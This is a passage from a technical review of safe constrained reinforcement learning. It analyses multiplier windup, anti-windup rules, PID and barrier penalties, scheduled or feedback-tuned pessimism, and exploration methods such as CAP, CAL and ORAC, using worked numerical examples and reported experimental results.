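After 1,000 updates in the five-critic example, I is 1,485 and λ is about 74 with the gains from the table. If new data then halves the critics' disagreement, the bound falls to 22.2. This is 2.76 below the limit, so I falls by 2.76 at each update. λ takes about 520 updates to fall to 2.5 and about 540 to reach zero. The true cost was 19 throughout, so the agent was safe before the windup began.

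The other two terms barely speed this up. The proportional term lowers λ by only 0.28, and the derivative term ignores decreases. In general,

unwinding time = windup time × (excess before) / (room after).

If the bound had fallen only to 24.5 and the agent's behaviour then stayed the same, unwinding would take 2,970 updates, three times as long as the windup. An agent under a high λ would probably lower its estimated cost further if it could, which would shorten the unwinding.

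Strict constraints make the imbalance worse. Cost cannot fall below zero, so the integral I can shrink by at most d per update, while a bad policy can increase it by much more. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the agent must stay safe with 99.9% probability. A perfectly safe agent beats that target by only 0.1 percentage points, so I falls by 0.001 per update. One update with a policy that is safe half the time adds 0.499, which takes a perfectly safe agent 499 updates to undo.

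### Anti-windup rules

The simplest rule puts a ceiling on I. With a ceiling of 200 in the five-critic example, the integral term adds at most 10 to λ, and λ returns to 2.5 a little over 50 updates after the bound falls. Capping λ alone would not do this, because if I keeps growing while λ is at its cap, λ stays there until I has come back down.

Peng and colleagues use another rule, integral separation, which stops or slows the accumulation while the violation is large. In their main simulation, the algorithm adds nothing to I when the violation is above 0.2, 30% of the violation when it is between 0.05 and 0.2, and the full violation when it is smaller. An earlier version of the work, *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), traces the idea to methods that keep industrial PID controllers from saturating.

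The test task was a simulated car that should follow another closely without coming within two metres of it. Five training runs started from unsafe policies, with a required safety of 99.9%. Without integral separation, the integral term I rose sharply and the car soon became 100% safe, but I then declined so slowly that the car kept earning poor rewards. Integral separation removed the problem. This is direct evidence that windup can make an agent over-conservative, although the windup here came from a bad starting policy, not an unreachable bound.

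Integral separation would give little protection against a bound that stays slightly out of reach. Small violations still count in full toward the integral, so a persistent small excess adds up without limit. If the excess is always large, the integral term never acts, and only the proportional term restrains the agent.

The method was otherwise fairly easy to tune. With a required safety of 90%, changing one setting at a time by a factor of up to four lowered average reward by at most 8% and safety by at most 1.8 percentage points. But the best controller gains for one task may not suit another. Peng and colleagues used four times the proportional gain and a thirtieth of the integral gain for a real wheeled robot avoiding a moving obstacle.

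*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* uses a third rule, the moving average mentioned earlier, which lets old errors fade: I ← I + w(Δ − I). For w = 0.01, the average in the five-critic example would return to zero 43 updates after the bound falls, whether the windup had lasted 1,000 updates or 100,000.

This method is especially relevant because its cost critic is trained to overestimate, and the multiplier depends on its estimates. On a task where a car drives to goals among hazards, with a budget of 25, proportional control alone earned little reward. Ordinary PID often violated the constraint and earned erratic rewards, while the version with the moving average met the constraint and earned good rewards. This suggests that a PID controller needs some protection when its signal is pessimistic, but poorly chosen gains could also explain the erratic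 runs. The paper's pseudocode also replaces the Δ − I in its text with max(0, Δ − I), which would never let I fall and so would bring back the windup problem.

### How close do automatic updates come to the best fixed multiplier?

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether it would be better to keep λ fixed if the right value were known in advance. They trained agents on four navigation tasks with a budget of 25, trying many different fixed multipliers with ten random seeds and 10 million steps for each. They took the multiplier at which the final cost matched the budget as the best one.

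The best fixed multiplier differed from task to task, and reward dropped quickly above it. The ordinary automatic update matched the best fixed multiplier when a robot moved in circles (Circle1) or drove to goals (Goal1), and earned more reward when it pressed buttons (Button1) or pushed an object (Push1). Spoor and colleagues attribute the gain to the automatic multiplier starting near zero, which lets the agent learn to earn reward before it corrects its cost, while a fixed multiplier makes it cautious from the start. A pessimistic critic could remove this advantage, because its uncertainty is greatest early in training and would push λ up before the agent has learned the task.

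They also compared, over six seeds, the ordinary update with PI control, which uses only the proportional and integral terms. The table shows the best reward the agent earned while within the budget and how often it exceeded the budget after first reaching it.

| Task | Best reward: ordinary | Best reward: PI | Time over budget: ordinary | Time over budget: PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle1 | 46.99 | 47.82 | 44.7% | 17.3% |
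| Goal1 | 18.76 | never reached budget | 47.3% | – |
| Button1 | 5.23 | 4.17 | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push1 | 3.04 | 3.63 | 20.8% | 2.2% |

PI control made λ smoother on all four tasks, but it gave better results on only two. Spoor and colleagues conclude that it cannot serve as a replacement without careful tuning.

Their settings barely tested proportional damping, however, because both gains were 0.0001, so the proportional term never added more than one extra update's worth of the current error. Stooke and colleagues used a proportional gain 250 to 1,000 times the integral gain in their steadiest runs. The integral gain of 0.0001 was also only 1/350 of the ordinary update's step size, 0.035. At 20,000 steps per update, 10 million steps allow 500 updates, which would raise λ by only about 1.25 if the cost stayed 25 above the budget. The fixed multipliers that Spoor and colleagues tried went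 up to 7.5 on Goal1 and 8 on Button1, but only to 2 on Circle1. The PI controller may have been too slow for the tasks that needed a large λ.

A March 2026 extension of the study covers eight tasks with ten seeds and adds robots with speed limits. The new runs include a stricter budget of 10 on the navigation tasks, which is the same limit that a constant conservatism gap of 15 would produce from a budget of 25.

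On the original four tasks, reward rose almost in a straight line with cost as the budget varied. This is the straight-line case described earlier, so the right λ should be about the same for strict and loose budgets. In the small example above, a straight line also means no friction, which may be partly why the ordinary update oscillated on these tasks.

### A penalty that starts before the limit

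*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticises Lagrangian methods because λ takes time to reach the right value after a violation occurs, and because an agent approaching the budget from below receives no penalty until it exceeds the budget.

The second criticism holds only when λ has fallen to zero, because a positive λ penalizes every unit of cost, even when the total is below the budget. But λ will usually be zero for an agent that has stayed well within its budget for a long time, and nothing then slows the agent's approach to the limit.

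Their method, PCPO, replaces the multiplier with a barrier, a penalty that rises as the agent nears the limit. With g for the estimated cost minus the budget, the penalty is

−(1/τ) log(−g) if g ≤ −1/τ²,

and continues as a straight line with slope τ above that point. The slope plays the role of λ. It is 1/(τ × slack) inside the budget and never exceeds τ. For τ = 10, the weight on cost is 0.02 at a slack of 5, then 1 at a slack of 0.1, and 10 from a slack of 0.01 onwards.

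The barrier has no memory, so it can't wind up. If a pessimistic bound can't be satisfied, the weight on cost stays at τ and drops as soon as the bound falls. Until then, the barrier behaves like a multiplier stuck at its cap, and choosing τ involves the same trade-off as choosing that cap.

Near the cost limit, PCPO also gives the agent a bonus for actions that strongly affect the cost. The bonus is meant to guide exploration along the boundary, but it depends on the absolute size of the effect, so it rewards raising the cost as much as lowering it.

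Yang and colleagues compared PCPO with six other methods on four running robots with speed limits, using six seeds. PCPO kept its average cost within the budget on all four and earned the most reward of any method that met the budget. On the two-legged walker, it earned 3,572, against 2,785 for an ordinary Lagrangian method. They did not test a PID controller, so the comparison doesn't show whether a barrier works better than a well-damped multiplier.

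## Can pessimism be scheduled, or tuned by feedback from real costs?

Better control of the multiplier doesn't help if no policy can satisfy the constraint under the pessimistic cost bound. The other option is to lower that bound as training goes on. A designer can fix the rate in advance or make it depend on the agent's measured costs.

### A margin that shrinks on schedule

OptPess-LP needs a safe baseline policy to run while it waits for its estimates to improve. Liu and colleagues also propose a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, for a designer who has no such policy but knows that one exists and what it costs. In episode k (here k counts episodes), it tightens the constraint to

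J_C(π) + ε_k ≤ d, with ε_k = 5H²√(|S|³|A|) × (L + 1)/√(kL),

where L is a slowly growing logarithmic term. The margin ε_k therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√k. It depends only on the episode number, not on which states the agent has visited.

For the media-streaming task described earlier, with 21 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, the constant factor in ε_k is about 68,000, even though no episode can cost more than 10. At 95% confidence, ε_k is about 280,000 in the first episode and still 377 in the millionth. With a budget of 5, the tightened budget d − ε_k stays negative for about 7 billion episodes. Costs can't be negative, so no policy satisfies the tightened constraint until then.

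The algorithm can run anyway because it never solves the constrained problem directly. For any multiplier λ, dynamic programming finds the policy with the best combination of reward and cost, whether or not that policy meets the constraint. The multiplier then changes by

λ ← max(0, λ + estimated cost + ε_k − d).

With ε_k, λ rises by about 280,000 in the first episode even if the policy's estimated cost is zero, whereas it would otherwise fall by 5. Liu and colleagues intend this faster growth because it makes the next policy more cautious.

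The growth of λ does less damage than it would in an ordinary primal-dual method, because the weight on cost is λ/η_k, where η_k = slack × H × √k. With a slack of 4, λ reaches about 700 million after a million episodes, but the weight is only about 18,000. That is still far too high for reward to matter, since an episode earns at most 10.

The agent will probably keep exploring, however. OptPess-PrimalDual is pessimistic only through ε_k, and it deliberately underestimates the cost of each action, especially those it has rarely tried. When the cost multiplier is high, unfamiliar actions therefore look especially attractive, so the agent tries them and learns their costs. Some of these actions violate the real constraint, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm does so in its early episodes.

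What they guarantee is bounded violation: with high probability, the total

max(0, Σ (J_C(π_k) − d))

stays below a fixed limit however long training continues. The proof shows that estimation errors and the final multiplier add at most an amount of order √K over K episodes, and that the sum of the margins is large enough to cancel this growth.

Safe episodes can offset unsafe ones in the sum. A thousand episodes at a cost of 9 exceed a budget of 5 by 4,000, and 4,000 later episodes at a cost of 4 cancel that excess. The limit is also very loose. Its main term is (H − d) times the number of episodes until ε_k falls to half the slack. For the streaming task, that number is about 48 billion, so the agent could incur the maximum cost in every one of those episodes without violating the guarantee.

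### Margins that work without offsetting

Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, add up only the positive part of each episode's violation, so a safe episode cannot offset an unsafe one. Under this stricter measure, having large enough margins in total no longer helps. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, shrinks the margin no faster than the errors it has to cover, which keeps the total violation nearly constant.

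A margin of this kind is useless if the cost swings straight through it, so FlexDOME also damps the multiplier:

λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(estimated cost + ε − d), kept between 0 and 4H/slack.

Here η is the step size and τ sets how quickly old violations fade. The cap prevents the multiplier from growing without limit while the tightened constraint can't be satisfied. For the streaming task, with a slack of 4, the cap would be 10. The designer needs to know the slack but doesn't need a safe policy.

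This safety slows learning. FlexDOME's bound on total reward shortfall over T episodes grows as T^(5/6), compared with √T for OptPess-PrimalDual under its more lenient measure. Under these bounds, halving the average shortfall per episode takes 64 times as many episodes for FlexDOME and four times as many for OptPess-PrimalDual. In tests on small problems, FlexDOME kept violations in each episode near zero.

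### CAP's penalty for model error

A fixed schedule has to allow for the worst case, because it can't respond to what happens. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use measured costs instead. In their method, CAP, the agent learns a model of the environment and plans inside it. A policy can look safe in the model and be unsafe in reality, so CAP starts from a bound on the difference:

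J_C(π) ≤ expected total, in the model, of γᵗ [c(s, a) + γβD(s, a)].

D(s, a) is the distance between the model's probabilities for the next state and the true ones. β is a scale large enough to cover any policy's future cost. The bound adds up the model's errors along the policy's path in the model, each weighted by the cost it could cause.

Since nobody knows D, CAP replaces it with an estimate u that is probably at least as large. When states and actions are few enough to list, the planning problem becomes a linear program. Its variables ρ(s, a) are the discounted shares of time that the agent spends in each state taking each action:

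maximise Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ)
subject to Σ ρ(s, a) [c(s, a) + γβu(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d.

Further constraints make the shares consistent with the model, so that the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it. After n tries of an action, the theorem uses

u(s, a) = √( (|S| / 8n) × ln(4|S||A| / δ) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, any policy that solves this program has a true cost within the budget. A slightly larger u extends the guarantee to every policy used during training.

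Ma and colleagues concede that this penalty is so conservative that the program may have no solution. Their test environment is an 8×8 grid with four actions, γ = 0.99, and a budget of 0.1, apparently for the average cost per step. If β is 100, the largest possible future cost, the penalty at 95% confidence is about 880/√n per step. Reducing it to 0.1 would take nearly 80 million tries of an action, but the whole experiment collects only 15,000 samples.

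### Tuning κ with measured costs

In practice, CAP replaces the theorem's penalty with κ/√n on the grid, and with κ times a neural-network uncertainty estimate on larger tasks. After each episode, it compares the measured cost with the budget and updates the pessimism coefficient:

κ ← max(0, κ + α(J_C − d)).

Ma and colleagues call this proportional-integral control, but the printed formula contains only the integral term. The formula is the ordinary multiplier update applied to κ instead of λ.

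CAP chooses the first κ on the grid by starting at 10 and halving it until the linear program has a solution. This removes estimated infeasibility at the start, provided that the problem without a penalty is feasible. But the largest κ tried that permits some policy may still be too small to make that policy safe.

Feedback can also correct κ after pessimistic estimates have made the constraint look infeasible. If κ is so high that the agent does almost nothing, the measured cost is low, so κ falls. A multiplier driven by the pessimistic bound would keep rising in the same situation.

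The update also determines where κ settles. If the penalised constraint is binding, the model's estimated cost plus the penalty equals d. Feedback also pushes the measured cost towards d. Once κ settles, the penalty therefore equals the amount by which the model underestimates the current policy's cost, and the conservatism gap is zero. The policy then uses its full cost budget but has no safety margin.

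### What the CAP experiments found

Ma and colleagues ran 100 grid simulations with random rewards and costs, training 30 successive policies in each. CAP's policies never exceeded the budget and earned an average return of 0.494. With no penalty, the return was 0.50, but about 10 of the 30 policies exceeded the budget. With κ fixed at 0.1, an average of 0.7 policies per simulation exceeded it and the return fell to 0.454, because a single fixed value was too low for some grids and too high for others.

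The count of zero violations probably leaves out the first iteration. Ma and colleagues report that CAP's first policies earned more reward on average than the best safe policy, which policies within the budget can't do, and they explain that CAP may break the constraint at the start.

The larger tasks were HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a speed limit, and Car-Racing, where the agent sees only images and any skid counts as a cost. For these, CAP samples hundreds of action sequences and simulates them in its model. If enough meet the penalised constraint, it keeps those with the highest reward. Otherwise, it keeps those with the lowest cost and ignores reward.

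| κ | HalfCheetah: return | Cost (limit 152) | Violating episodes | Car-Racing: return | Cost (limit 0) | Violating episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588 | 198.1 | 80.0 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184.0 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 179.9 | 70.0 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149.0 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 111.5 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30.3 |
| 10 | −37 | 5.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52.0 |
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 144.3 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93.3 |

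With κ = 10, the agent learned almost nothing about reward on either task. CAP has no multiplier, so this is direct evidence that too much pessimism can stop an agent from doing its task even without one. On Car-Racing, κ = 10 also led to more violations than κ = 1.

On HalfCheetah, adapting κ raised the return by a third compared with κ = 1, but led to 1.7 violating episodes in about 100. Almost all of the gain came from using more of the cost limit. Both agents earned about 10 reward per unit of cost, but the adaptive agent used 95% of the limit and the κ = 1 agent used 73%.

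PPO-Lagrangian, a standard model-free primal-dual method, reached a similar return of 1,437 at a cost of 150.7, with 108 violating episodes. It trained for ten times as long as CAP, so its violation rate was about 11%, compared with about 2% for CAP. It had no violations in its first 100,000 steps, the length of CAP's whole run, because it had not yet learned to run fast.

On Car-Racing, PPO-Lagrangian ended with zero cost and a return of −3.2 because, as Ma and colleagues explain, the car had stopped moving. With CAP, the car kept driving, but it skidded in nearly half of the roughly 200 episodes.

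The Car-Racing result provides little evidence about feedback that relaxes pessimism. With a limit of zero, the measured cost cannot fall below the limit, so the update can raise κ but not lower it. In effect, the experiment tested a schedule that starts with little pessimism and adds more after each skid. That probably explains why adaptive CAP earned more reward than the agent with κ fixed at 1 but also skidded in three times as many episodes.

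The printed update rule also differs from the one used for these results. The paper's settings list Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step to roughly the learning rate, however large the error. On HalfCheetah, κ started at 1 with a learning rate of 0.1. Under the printed rule with α = 0.1, a single episode at a cost of 5.4 would lower κ by 14.7. With Adam, lowering κ from 10 to 1 would take about 90 episodes, nearly the whole run, so the starting value still matters even though κ adapts.

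### Where feedback falls short

CAP raises κ only after the measured cost has exceeded the budget, and lowers it whenever the cost is below. An agent that stays safe therefore becomes steadily less cautious until it violates the constraint again. Adding up the updates over N episodes shows what the rule does ensure:

average measured cost ≤ d + (κ_N − κ₀)/(αN).

If κ stays bounded, the average cost ends up at or below the budget d. But if the average is d and episode costs are spread symmetrically around it, half of the episodes still exceed the budget.

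The feedback is also noisy, because on the larger tasks CAP measures each policy's cost from one episode. Suppose episode costs have a standard deviation of 5 and α = 0.01. Chance alone then moves κ by about 0.05 per episode, or about 0.5 over 100 episodes if nothing corrects the drift. In the earlier five-critic example, raising the pessimism coefficient from 2 to 3 was enough to rule out a safe action. A smaller α reduces this noise in κ but also slows its response to real danger.

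Adapting κ also gives up the theorem's guarantee, which requires the penalty to cover the model's error for every state and action. Feedback only shows whether κ was large enough for the policy the agent has just run. The next policy may enter a region where the model is much worse. Raising κ afterwards would make the agent more cautious everywhere, including where the model is accurate.

An algorithm that tunes κ and also has a multiplier λ contains two feedback loops, which can destabilise each other. CAP avoids this, but many designs with pessimistic critics do have a multiplier. Take the small example from the discussion of oscillation, where λ changes at 0.01 times the excess cost. Let λ now follow a pessimistic bound with penalty κσ, where the disagreement σ is the same for every action, and let κ change at α times the excess in measured cost. If x is the distance of the true cost from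 the budget, then

x‴ + Ax″ + 0.01x′ + 0.01ασx = 0,

where A is the friction described earlier. The system settles only if A is greater than ασ. In the small example A was zero and the swings kept a constant size. With the second loop, they grow, however slowly κ changes. A proportional term in λ with a gain above ασ is enough to stabilise this example. For α = 0.01 and σ = 2.83, that means a gain above 0.028.

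### Feedback that targets a violation rate

Some newer methods count violations instead of averaging costs. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a rule that controls how conservative a set of allowed choices is:

Δ ← Δ + η(err − a),

where err is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, and a is the acceptable violation rate. With a = 0.1 and η = 1, a violation adds 0.9 and each safe step subtracts 0.1, so caution returns to its earlier level after nine safe steps. A designer can therefore aim for violations in 10% of steps, whereas CAP's rule controls only the average cost. The technique is called adaptive conformal inference.

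*Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) also accounts for the size of each violation. It limits the long-run violation rate to a and the average violation cost to a/b, where b sets the sensitivity to cost. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses similar feedback to determine when a backup controller should take over. It guarantees that the average error rate approaches a limit the designer chooses, but it may still allow individual unsafe steps.

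Measured data can also mislead, because changing the policy changes the situations the agent meets. In an experiment in *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), a standard conformal method underestimated risk when the policy changed. The paper's method controlled the risk by starting from safe settings and moving towards more aggressive ones.

Feedback can also act before an episode exceeds its budget. SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost a safe prior policy would incur from then on. If the sum would exceed the budget d, the prior policy takes over. With a budget of 25 and a cost of 15 so far, the agent may continue if the estimate is 9, but must hand over before it exceeds 10. An inflated estimate would still make the prior policy take over too early, or even from the first step.

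### Changing the budget instead

Tightening the budget has the same effect as adding a constant to every cost, so a designer can schedule the budget and leave the cost estimate unchanged. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) introduce Simmer, a method that starts with a strict budget and gradually loosens it. They had observed that stricter budgets produced smaller bursts of cost early in training. Simmer also gives the agent its remaining budget as an input, so the agent can behave differently after a costly start.

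Sootla and colleagues tested Simmer on Safety Gym tasks with point and car robots, raising the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5 and using PID control of λ. Over five runs, Simmer earned about the same reward as PID control alone and generally had lower costs during training. It needed more data, because the agent in effect learns a series of policies. Simmer also assumes that the agent can do its task under even the strictest budget. If it can't, starting with a strict budget makes the problem infeasible, which the schedule was meant to prevent.

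Two variants use feedback to adjust the budget. PI Simmer compares measured costs with a planned schedule and raises or lowers the budget accordingly, with a rule to limit windup. Q Simmer learns by trial and error whether to raise, keep or lower the budget. On a pendulum task, both reduced the number of violating episodes after an initial burst of violations. PI Simmer did better, but it had the advantage of a schedule chosen in advance. When the constraint applied only to average cost, showing the agent its remaining budget prevented almost all violations, so scheduling was unnecessary.

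Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, start with a loose budget. An episode earns reward only if its total cost stays within the budget, so an untrained policy under a strict budget almost never earns reward and has little to learn from. Their method, CurlTrac, picks the budget closest to the final one at which the current policy still earns an average reward of at least 0.5. If the policy can't average 0.5 even without a budget, the threshold is whatever it earns without one.

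They analyse a binary tree with H levels, in which only one of the 2^H paths meets the final budget. A random agent needs 2^H attempts on average to find it, while the curriculum needs on the order of H³. At 95% confidence, their formula gives about 2,750 attempts for 12 levels and 12,400 for 20, compared with averages of 4,096 and about a million without a curriculum.

Tzannetos and colleagues also trained a language model to solve maths problems within a strict limit on the length of its answers. CurlTrac reached 72–74% accuracy within the limit, compared with 61–62% when the model was trained under the final limit from the start. A fixed exponential schedule worked well when all tasks had the same final budget but gave inconsistent results when budgets differed.

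Starting with a loose constraint avoids infeasibility but allows violations during training. Those violations are harmless if the cost is answer length, but unacceptable if it is real collisions. A designer can start loose in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) first trains without a constraint, uses the result to set an initial budget, and then lowers the budget to zero in equal steps.

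Budgets can also change within an episode. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) recomputes the budget at every step by dividing the remaining budget evenly over the remaining steps, then converting it to a discounted total. With γ = 0.99 and a budget of 25 for 1,000 steps, the agent starts with a discounted budget of 2.5. Halfway through, the discounted budget falls to about 1.0 if the agent has used 20 of the 25, or rises to about 4.0 if it has used only 5. An agent that was too cautious early on can therefore use the leftover budget later.

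### Adjusting the penalty weight

Other methods adapt the weight on cost without changing the budget or the cost estimate. *SIT-LMPC* (2026), a method for planning repeated tasks, notes that very large constant penalties can make safety dominate performance. It samples different weights while running to find ones that produce feasible paths. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards safe actions inside the budget and gradually turns this reward into a penalty as the agent crosses the limit.

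In *OSIL* (2026), which learns from recorded behaviour, an adaptive weight consistently gave safer policies than a fixed one across five seeds. But the results were sensitive to the setting that controls the adaptation, so the designer still had to tune that setting.

An agent that learns only from recorded data also lacks the feedback that CAP depends on, because it can't run its policy to measure the cost. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore raises its penalty weight whenever the estimated cost exceeds a threshold. If that estimate is too high for every policy, the weight keeps rising, and no measured cost is available to correct it.

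## Can the agent gather the data that would lower the bound?

Collecting data lowers the bound only for the behaviour that the data cover, whereas lowering the pessimism coefficient makes the agent less cautious everywhere, even where its cost estimates are poor. In the five-critic example, halving the disagreement was enough to bring the bound at k = 3 below the budget. So the bound has to match the true cost only where the agent needs to act. But a high bound keeps the agent away from the actions it would have to try to collect that data.

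### CAL's quadratic penalty

Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), the method of Wu and colleagues, uses the pessimistic bound U = μ + kσ in both the policy's objective and the multiplier update. It then adds a quadratic term, so that the policy maximises

J_R − λ(U − d) − (c/2)(U − d)² if U > d − λ/c,

and J_R alone otherwise. Here c is a fixed penalty coefficient, not a cost. Differentiating with respect to U gives the weight that the policy actually puts on cost, the effective multiplier:

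max(0, λ − c(d − U)).

With d = 25, λ = 5 and c = 10, a bound of 25.3, slightly over budget, gives an effective multiplier of 8. The ordinary update with a step size of 0.05 would need 200 steps to raise λ that far. If the bound is 24.7, the effective multiplier is 2, and at 24.5 or below it is zero. The agent therefore stops cutting its cost soon after it returns within budget, even if λ is still high.

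The extra weight is c times the current excess, so it acts as a proportional term with gain c. Like the proportional term in a PID controller, it can't stop λ from growing when no policy can meet the bound. CAL avoids this mainly by using little pessimism. Wu and colleagues set k = 0.5 on all tasks but one, where they used 0.8. At k = 0.5, the bound in the five-critic example is 19.4, only 0.4 above the true cost.

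### Why a steadier policy lowers the bound

A policy that swings back and forth spreads its data over many behaviours. Suppose disagreement is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, as the count-based penalties are. An agent that divides its time equally among ten behaviours then has about 3.2 times as much disagreement on each as an agent that sticks to one. If the quadratic term keeps the policy near one good solution, the critics are trained repeatedly on data from that region, their predictions converge, and the bound there falls. The agent can then move a little closer to the true budget.

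Wu and colleagues back up the first step, from the quadratic term to a steadier policy, with an argument adapted from Platt and Barr. They define an energy for the training process, which for a binding constraint is

E = ½‖π̇‖² + ½(U − d)²,

where π̇ is the rate at which the policy changes. Its rate of change is −π̇ᵀAπ̇, where A is the friction matrix from the discussion of oscillation, now including the friction that c adds. For a large enough c, A is positive definite at a constrained local optimum and in some neighbourhood around it. The energy falls there, so the updates shrink.

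The proof doesn't give the size of this neighbourhood or show that training will reach it, and the local optimum may be poor. The proof also assumes that some policy meets the bound, and it treats U as a fixed function of the policy, although CAL depends on U changing as the critics learn.

The evidence for the second step, that a steadier policy reduces disagreement, is experimental. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the spread of the critics shrank towards zero during training and the bound came down towards the measured cost, which is direct evidence that the conservatism gap was closing. But more data would reduce disagreement even without the quadratic term, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the steadier policy.

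CAL gives the agent no special reason to try unfamiliar behaviour. Apart from random variation in its actions, the agent gathers data only by following its current policy. It can therefore miss a better, unfamiliar policy whose cost estimate is inflated.

### What the CAL experiments found

Wu and colleagues tested CAL with six random seeds on navigation tasks from Safety Gym and on running robots with speed limits. When data were limited, CAL did better than three other off-policy methods. One of these used PID control of the multiplier. Another, WCSAC, had the stricter goal of limiting the worst 10% of outcomes, so some loss of reward was expected. CAL also reached rewards comparable to those of on-policy methods trained on 5 million samples, with far fewer samples and violations. None of the on-policy methods met the constraint on every task.

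In the ablations, a larger k generally lowered cost, but too large a k held back reward. A larger c reduced oscillation but slowed reward learning. Wu and colleagues explain that a very large c penalizes the policy so heavily for crossing the pessimistic boundary that the boundary expands only slowly. With c = 0, severe oscillation hurt both reward and safety. The right c was 10 on most tasks, 100 for a four-legged robot and 1,000 for two other running robots.

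CAL with the quadratic term and k = 0.5 had far fewer violations and smaller cost swings than CAL without the term and with a much larger k. Some of the pessimism that designers add may therefore be compensating for unstable training.

Wu and colleagues also ran CAL on a commercial advertising platform for four weeks, with 204.8 million bidding records from 47,244 advertisers. The system bid for slots on the advertisers' behalf and had to maximise their total payments while meeting each advertiser's target return. The policy could change only once a week, after another 51.2 million records had come in, so a poor policy would stay in use all week.

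In the fourth week, CAL missed the return target in 17.3% of cases, against 19.5% for the best of the four competing methods. Its normalised payment score was 226, against 96. The normalised scores don't give the real amounts, and one method scored exactly 0 in the third week, so the ranking is more informative than the ratio. The trial shows that CAL can work with infrequent updates, but not that a shrinking bound was the reason, because it didn't include a version of CAL without one.

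CAL's settings don't suit every cost signal. In the running tasks, Wu and colleagues used the robot's speed as the cost, so every step was informative. Li and colleagues set the cost to 1 when the robot exceeded a speed limit and 0 otherwise. They found that CAL's usual 20 updates per environment step quickly made the policy over-conservative, so they cut the number to one. The policy probably became over-conservative because an error in the bound can move the multiplier 20 times before the next observation arrives.

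### Trying uncertain actions on purpose

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* separates the policy that the agent learns from the policy that collects its data. Its method, ORAC, trains a cautious policy in the same way as WCSAC. During training, however, it shifts each action in the direction that most increases

(μ_R + β_R σ_R) − λ̄ (μ_C − β_C σ_C).

The first bracket is an optimistic reward estimate and the second is an optimistic cost estimate, and β_R and β_C set how optimistic each one is. ORAC computes the cost estimate from the worst outcomes only, so the estimate stays risk-averse about chance outcomes but is optimistic about uncertainty from limited data. The weight λ̄ is CAL's effective multiplier with c = 1 and the optimistic cost in place of the pessimistic one. DOPE mixes optimism and pessimism in a similar way when it searches over transition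 models.

For the five critics, the lower cost bound at β_C = 1 is 15.2. The action that looked forbidden at k = 3 now looks low-cost, and its lower bound falls further as the critics disagree more. Once the agent has tried the action often enough, the lower and upper bounds meet near the true cost.

The maze with two routes, described earlier, tests this. The long route always costs 4 and the budget is 5, so overestimating its cost by more than 1 rules it out. The short route costs 2, or 20 when the guard is present. If the guard is present 15% of the time, the short route's average cost is 4.7, which is within the budget, but its cost in the worst 5% of episodes is far above it. In this setting, ORAC found the long route in all ten of its runs and WCSAC in six of ten. With the guard present 10% of the time, ORAC found it in eight of ten runs and WCSAC in three. If the methods were equally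 good, a gap this large in ORAC's favour would occur by chance about 4% of the time in either setting.

ORAC still needed help. The researchers gave all agents a small bonus for reaching one corner of the maze, because agents in early tests hadn't explored the long route enough.

The gains were smaller on larger tasks. In a building-energy simulation with a cost limit of 720, ORAC improved reward from −1,418 to −1,299, while average cost rose only from 623 to 630. In a task where a robot presses buttons, ORAC earned slightly less reward than WCSAC at one level of risk aversion and slightly more at another.

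On the button task, the final policy's average cost was 7.8 at β_C = 0.5, 5.4 at 1 and 5.9 at 1.5, so the least optimistic setting had the highest cost. More exploration may have helped the agent find lower-cost behaviour, but the two alternative settings had only four runs each, and costs varied widely between runs.

### What exploration costs, and how to limit it

A lower bound can't distinguish a safe unfamiliar action from a dangerous one. Suppose the critics' mean prediction for a second action is 28, with a standard deviation of 14. Its lower bound is 14, so it looks even better than the first action at 15.2, but trying it breaks the budget if the mean is right.

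ORAC limits this risk by keeping the exploratory action close to the cautious policy's action, and it shrinks the permitted distance to zero over training. The weight λ̄ also rises when even the optimistic cost is over budget. Neither rule caps the true cost of exploring, and the paper states that ORAC doesn't guarantee safety during training.

Li and colleagues try to add such a cap. Their method, COX-Q, first chooses a direction for exploration. If the average predicted cost is within the budget, it explores in the direction that increases the optimistic reward (the published pseudocode also subtracts a cost term here). If that cost is over budget, the step must not lower the optimistic reward or raise the optimistic cost.

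For example, suppose an action consists of steering and speed. Each unit of steering adds 1 to the reward and nothing to the cost, while each unit of speed adds 3 to the reward and 1 to the cost. With λ = 1, the combined gradient is 1 for steering and 2 for speed, so the agent would go faster and incur more cost. COX-Q removes the speed component, which raises the cost, and changes only the steering.

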